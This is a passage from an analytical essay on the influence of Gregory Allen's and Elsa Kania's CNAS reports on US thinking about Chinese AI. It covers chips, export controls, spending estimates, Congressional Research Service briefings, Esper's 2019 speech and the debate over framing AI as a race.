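Allen's Chinese contacts were frank about four weaknesses.

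The first was **talent**. The Tsinghua study counted 28,536 AI specialists in the United States and 18,232 in China. It counted 5,518 top specialists in the United States and 977 in China, which put China eighth in the world. These numbers depend heavily on who counts as a specialist. The United States led by 17 to 1 in the LinkedIn data that Kania had used, but by less than 2 to 1 in Tsinghua's overall count. Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent investor in Chinese AI, thought the shortage of top specialists mattered little because the hard discoveries had been made and companies now needed many competent engineers to apply them. Many of the people Allen met disagreed.

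If every device has to use a company's patents to meet a **technical standard**, the company can earn money from them for years, as Qualcomm did with an early mobile phone standard. Chinese companies had done well in 5G standards and wanted to do the same in AI. Programmers build AI systems with shared tools called **software frameworks**. The most popular ones, including Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, came from American companies.

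Semiconductors were the most urgent problem. In 2018, American export restrictions quickly brought the Chinese telecoms company ZTE close to bankruptcy. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior legislators that China had to learn from this "disaster" and develop its own chips and basic software.

### Why Allen expected chips to matter most

Allen doubted the view, common in 2019, that data would be China's advantage in AI. Most data is useful for only one purpose, so even a large collection of medical records does not help anyone build a driverless car. For some tasks, programs could generate their own data. AlphaGo's successor had learned Go entirely by playing against itself and was far stronger than the version that had studied human games. Both training and simulation need enormous computing power, so he expected chips to become the main focus of competition outside military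 AI. He credited Tim Hwang, a member of the CNAS task force, with first making this argument.

He also thought China could do well. Chinese firms were already good at designing chips. Huawei's Kirin 980 was one of only two smartphone processors in the world made with a 7-nanometre process (a smaller number generally means a more advanced chip). But TSMC, a Taiwanese company, had to manufacture it. China's best chipmaker, SMIC, was only just introducing a 14-nanometre process, which Intel had reached in 2014.

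Allen thought chips designed only for AI offered a way around this, because they could outperform general-purpose chips even when made with older equipment. Google claimed that its first AI chip, made with a 28-nanometre process already widely available in China, ran AI programs 15 to 30 times faster than ordinary processors. Beijing had also invested $20.5 billion through its first national chip fund, and a second fund would reportedly invest $44.5 billion.

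He also did not expect China to repeat the Soviet Union's failure in chipmaking. Soviet planners had given imported chipmaking equipment to the military first, so their civilian industry never became competitive. China used foreign technology, whether bought or stolen, to build companies that could sell to the world.

Allen concluded that over the following five years China would gain a lasting advantage in many markets for AI products and at least narrow the gap in many kinds of chips. He expected this unless China had a severe economic crisis or the United States made a major policy change to become more competitive.

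### How much was the state spending?

Allen wrote that Chinese government spending on its AI plans was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". His evidence was that the regional governments of Tianjin and Shanghai had each promised about $14.7 billion.

Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, reached a much lower figure for research and development. They started with the $63 billion that China's finance ministry reported for all public research and development in 2018, then used grant records and calls for proposals to estimate AI's share at roughly 1 to 3 percent of basic research and 3 to 10 percent of applied work. For military research they could only guess, by assuming that some of the ministry's unexplained science spending went to defence. They concluded that the total was probably a few billion dollars, and at most close to $10 billion. They had little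 confidence in the exact number but were fairly sure that it was not tens of billions a year.

The two estimates measure different things. Allen didn't specify a time period and included all spending on the plans, so several years of research and investment could add up to his figure. But he shouldn't have said "clearly", because promises by Chinese investment funds are a poor guide to what they spend. Acharya and Arnold reported that such funds had generally raised no more than a third of their targets and usually spent the money over periods of up to ten years. Shanghai's AI fund opened in August 2019 with a tenth of what the city had announced.

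Other Americans used even larger numbers. In July 2018 the Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson estimated that total Chinese spending on AI systems would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Commentators compared this figure with the Pentagon's planned $4 billion for AI research as if it were all government research money, which she had not said. Acharya and Arnold thought Chinese and American public spending on AI research was of the same order of magnitude. According to the South China Morning Post, a later CSET study of more than 18,300 contracts found that the PLA could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more. The United States may not have had a comfortable lead in military spending on AI, even though the largest figures for China were wrong.

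### Chips under export controls

American policy did change, though mainly to hold China back. In May 2019, three months after Allen's report, Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist, and in 2020 it stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Allen had been encouraged by a European deal to supply China with equipment for 7-nanometre chips, but the Dutch government never let its chip-equipment maker, ASML, deliver the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine that SMIC had ordered. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China.

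By then Allen was at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. In *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), he explained that the new rules targeted AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them and the parts for those machines. He had identified most of these dependencies in 2019, when he named limited access to advanced equipment and a shortage of skilled workers as the two main barriers to Chinese chipmaking.

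SMIC still reached 7 nanometres, which it had hoped to do in the early 2020s. In September 2023, analysts took apart a new Huawei phone and found a 7-nanometre SMIC processor. That month Apple launched a phone with a 3-nanometre chip from TSMC. SMIC was about two generations behind TSMC in both 2019 and 2023, so the gap in the most advanced chips did not narrow as Allen had predicted. Older processes also turned out to be less useful for AI than he had hoped, because the makers of the best AI chips, including Google, moved to newer ones.

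The export controls have had gaps, and Washington has loosened them. Allen reported in a 2025 CSIS paper that Huawei had used shell companies to get TSMC to make more than two million AI processors for it. In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had apparently built a prototype EUV machine. Nie, Dorsey and Egan responded on the CNAS site with a commentary whose title refers to an "export control loophole" fuelling Chinese chip production. Also in December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy in January 2026.

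### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese AI models lag American ones by less than Chinese chip factories lag TSMC. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download and which scored comparably on mathematics and programming tests.

That comparison makes DeepSeek look slightly more competitive than it was, because OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, in December 2024 but not yet released it. In 2026 Probasco and colleagues still placed the United States ahead in frontier models.

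Allen gave no comparable measurement in 2019, so nobody can calculate exactly how much the gap has narrowed. But a lag of a few months is hard to reconcile with the idea that chips alone would decide the contest. Chinese companies have built very good models despite worse access to chips, although the shortage may limit how many customers they can serve and experiments they can run.

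## How much did the reports change Washington's thinking?

The two reports mostly gave Washington evidence for a view it already held. Prominent Americans had described AI as a contest with China before either report came out, though several analysts, including Kania, thought "race" was the wrong word for it. Congress's researchers relied heavily on Kania for their account of the Chinese military. They never cited Allen's report, but a defence secretary made several of the same points in a speech nine months after it came out. Allen was working at the Pentagon by then.

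### The headlines

Reuters covered Kania's report on the day it came out. *China racing for AI military edge over U.S* (Stewart, 2017) opened with a facial recognition contest run by a research arm of the American intelligence agencies. Contestants had to identify passengers walking along an aircraft boarding ramp, and a Chinese start-up, Yitu Tech, won the top prize of $25,000. This was one of Kania's examples of technology the PLA might use, but it is stronger evidence about Chinese companies than about the Chinese military.

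The article's claims were more cautious than its headline. In the longer version that the NZ Herald ran, Kania acknowledged that much of her research was speculative. The article also quoted Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and head of a Pentagon advisory board. He had told an earlier CNAS conference that he assumed the American lead would last another five years, after which the two countries would "kind of be at the same level, possibly".

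Two days later, TNW's *China inches toward AI supremacy as US continues to ignore science* (2017) credited the five-year forecast to the CNAS analysis and omitted the "possibly", stating that the US lead would then vanish. TNW had read the Reuters article and may have confused Schmidt's forecast with Kania's findings, although Kania may also have mentioned his views in her report. The five years ended in late 2022, but Probasco and colleagues still put the United States ahead in frontier models in 2026.

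### What Congress's researchers used

The Congressional Research Service, a nonpartisan body that writes for members of Congress, published the first version of its main briefing on military AI five months after Kania's report. Daniel Hoadley, an Air Force fellow, wrote it, and Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the service, later updated it. The notes to the section on China show how much the service relied on Kania.

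| Version | Notes on China | Notes citing Kania's report | Allen's CNAS report |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 24 | 10 | Not yet published |
| January 2019 | 24 | 9 | Not yet published |
| November 2019 | 24 | 8 | Not cited |
| November 2020 | 26 | 8 | Not cited |

In the first version of the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), Hoadley cited Kania on the PLA's fear of a "generational gap", its drone swarms, its cyberattack tools and its lack of recent combat experience. Later versions also cited her on American policy. In the 2020 version, she is a source for the argument that the Pentagon needs more money to avoid an "innovation deficit", and the source for a warning that American and enemy AI systems, trained on different data, could interact unexpectedly. Through these reports, Congress received some of her concerns about accidents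 as well as her account of the competition.

The service also passed on some of Kania's doubts, such as the possibility that commanders who distrust their subordinates would distrust machines. It was less careful about military-civil fusion, writing that "few boundaries exist" between Chinese companies, universities, the military and the government, whereas she had described several obstacles to cooperation among them. All four versions also mention a display of 1,000 drones at an air show, which is no better evidence of military capability than the smaller formations Kania described.

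The Congressional Research Service broadened a remark about ethics as it revised its briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. Kania had written that the PLA was "likely less constrained by the legal and ethical concerns prominent in US thinking". In the April 2018 version, Hoadley made a similar point about Chinese autonomous weapons, noting that little had been published on the subject in China. By January 2019, the briefing included a broader statement, citing Kania, that "U.S. competitors" in general might have fewer qualms. That statement remained in the November 2020 version, although Kania had by then found Chinese military scientists discussing law and ethics.

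The worst mistake in the first version had nothing to do with CNAS, and it shows that exaggerated ideas about Chinese spending were reaching Congress without help from Kania or Allen. Hoadley wrote that China's national plan included more than $150 billion in government funding by 2030, but that figure was the plan's target for the size of the core AI industry. By January 2019 the service had replaced it with the industry target for 2020 and added a note that no credible public figures existed for Chinese spending on military AI.

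The service never cited Allen's CNAS report, which is a little surprising because it knew his work. It repeatedly cited his 2017 Harvard study, as well as an article he wrote for CNN and, in 2020, a guide to AI he wrote at the Pentagon. His CNAS report may have seemed less useful for a briefing on military AI because so much of it was about companies and chips.

### The defence secretary's speech

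On 5 November 2019 Mark Esper, the defence secretary, spoke at a conference held by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body Congress had created the year before. Three of his points were very close to Allen's.

| Subject | Allen, February 2019 | Esper, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone exports | Chinese companies sell drones with "significant amounts of combat autonomy" | Chinese manufacturers sell drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy" |
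| Robot submarines | A long-range robot submarine might threaten a carrier group at a fraction of the group's cost | China is investing in cheap, long-range autonomous submarines to counter American naval power |
| Leapfrogging | China's leaders see a chance to leapfrog the United States | China "believes it can leapfrog our current technology" |

By the time of the speech, Allen had joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had set up in June 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces. Defense One's *SecDef* identified him as the centre's chief of strategy and communications and referred readers to his CNAS report for more on the drones.

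There is no direct evidence that Allen or his office wrote these passages. Esper named neither Allen nor CNAS in his prepared speech, published as *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. The details could have come from elsewhere, since Ziyan, the maker of the Blowfish drone, advertised its products openly and Pentagon staff had their own sources on Chinese submarines. The similarity shows that Allen's points were circulating at the top of the Pentagon, but not how they got there.

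Esper also left out half of Allen's argument. His prepared speech did not include Allen's findings that Chinese officials feared an arms race, and that China was short of top researchers and depended on foreign chips. Esper said instead that the first nation to harness AI would have "a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many, many years", and added, "We have to get there first." In the discussion afterwards, he compared AI to the space race.

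Esper was more careful about the drones. Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* reported that he had stressed the word "advertised" and interpreted this as doubt about the manufacturers' claims. Defense One's headline, "China Is Exporting Killer Robots to the Mideast", had no such qualification. The Congressional Research Service cited the Defense One article in its update the same month. Its 2020 version quoted Esper's sentence, including "advertised", as evidence that possible adversaries were pursuing lethal autonomous weapons, although the sentence described a manufacturer's sales pitch.

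### From CNAS to the commission

Schmidt chaired the NSCAI and Robert Work was its vice-chair. Both had links to CNAS and had made up their minds about AI before Kania's report appeared. On 1 November 2017, four weeks before the report was published, Breaking Defense ran an article about the two men headlined "Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' is Now". In an interview that month, Work said the Pentagon could not solve the problem by itself.

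CNAS had other ways to reach officials besides its reports. Hoadley interviewed Scharre in September 2017 while researching the congressional briefing. In January 2018 Scharre testified at a House hearing on China's pursuit of emerging technologies, where the subcommittee's chairman called for a "national level effort" to keep America's lead in AI. These contacts make it hard to separate one report's influence from that of the people connected with it.

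The NSCAI's interim report, published in November 2019, had five priorities: research, military and intelligence uses of AI, talent, protecting American technology and international cooperation. Kania had made similar recommendations on research, talent and protecting technology. Many other people had too, so the overlap does not show that the commissioners took these ideas from her. The commission warned in its final report in 2021 that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI.

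Washington's thinking also influenced CNAS. Robert Work had been promoting military AI since his time at the Pentagon. His views help explain why CNAS published on the subject, so they can't count as a result of what it published.

### What was already under way?

American officials were worried about foreign AI well before November 2017. The Third Offset began before 2016, and since at least that year the intelligence agencies had listed AI as an emerging and disruptive technology in their annual threat assessment. In November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz warned against "ceding leadership" in AI to "China, Russia, and other foreign governments".

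Lawmakers were also pursuing some of the policies Kania recommended before she published her report. Reuters reported that members of both parties had introduced bills that month to tighten the rules on foreign investment. They were responding to an unreleased Pentagon document, which warned that Chinese firms were getting sensitive AI technology by buying stakes in American companies. Congress passed a law on the subject in 2018. Kania's report did not prompt the bills, though it may have helped their supporters.

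The White House and the Pentagon published AI strategies within a week of Allen's report, too soon for it to have shaped them. The Congressional Research Service had already noted on 30 January 2019 that the Pentagon had a classified AI strategy.

China's government had also encouraged Americans to think in these terms. Its 2017 plan called AI a focus of international competition, and every version of the congressional briefing quoted the phrase. A reader who had never heard of CNAS could have concluded from the plan that Beijing wanted to win that competition.

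Kania's report probably changed what congressional staff knew about the PLA. Without it, Hoadley would have had little to say about how Chinese officers thought AI would affect command, or why they might not trust it. But Kania probably didn't persuade Congress that China was a rival. The Congressional Research Service called China the "most ambitious competitor" to the United States until November 2020, when it changed this to "closest competitor", citing Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers*.

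### Is it a race?

Race framing describes AI as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. Kania objected to one version of it in an April 2018 article called *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*. She argued that the comparison with an arms race is misleading because AI is a technology with many uses rather than a weapon. But the subtitle of her own CNAS report referred to "Military Revolution" and "China's Future Military Power", which journalists readily presented as a race.

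Later that year, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding argued more broadly in *Beyond the AI Arms Race* that American and Chinese AI depend on each other for people, research and money, so a gain for one country is not always a loss for the other. Allen's evidence on foreign co-authors and DJI's American software supports their argument.

Ding and Kania appeared on the same panel before Congress's China commission in June 2019. Ding's view that the United States led in foundational AI is compatible with Kania's concern about the PLA, because a country can be behind in research and still build AI weapons that threaten its rival.

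Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, described three dangers in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. Talk of a race could make governments less willing to cooperate, even if nobody was racing. A real race could lead developers to neglect safety and could increase the risk of conflict. The winner of a race might also have too much power.

The PLA's reaction to Work's speeches on the Third Offset is some evidence that talk alone can encourage a rival. But PLA officers had their own reasons for wanting better technology and might have turned to AI even if Work had said nothing.

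In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre tested the term "arms race" against the academic definition and concluded that military spending on AI was too small to qualify. He still worried that competition would push armed forces to use systems before testing them properly. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, had warned of an AI arms race at a Washington summit on AI and security in November 2017. The congressional briefing cites his point that such a race would make it riskier to field systems nobody fully understands.

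There is strong evidence that the competition is real and not just a misunderstanding caused by a metaphor. Chinese leaders say that AI is critical to military power, and many of the PLA's purchase requests are aimed at American strengths. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips for similar reasons.

But unlike a race, most military AI development has no finishing line. Better software for finding submarines does not prevent the other side from improving its own a year later. Esper's claim that the first country to get there would dominate is more plausible for AI that can do AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly. Kania and Allen wrote about drones, command systems and chips, and neither based their argument on that possibility.

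The clearest Chinese response to any of this work was the September 2018 white paper that drew on Allen's Harvard study. It shows that at least some Chinese analysts read American work on the subject and drew a cautious lesson from it, but it does not show how Beijing received either CNAS report.

### "Our adversaries are not slowing down"

The US government has since openly framed AI development as a race. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. The same year, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and that the belief that it was racing was being used to justify American haste.

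That belief also matters in the 2026 debate on slowing AI development. In 2019, Esper summarised the argument against slowing down when he said, "Our adversaries are not slowing down, and the United States cannot afford to". He was asking Congress to pass the defence budget on time, but the same reasoning applies to any proposal for a pause. People who want one have to show either that China would slow down too or that the United States could safely do so alone. Allen's conversations with Chinese officials who feared an arms race and Kania's proposal for talks are then the most relevant parts of the CNAS reports, and Esper left both out of his speech.
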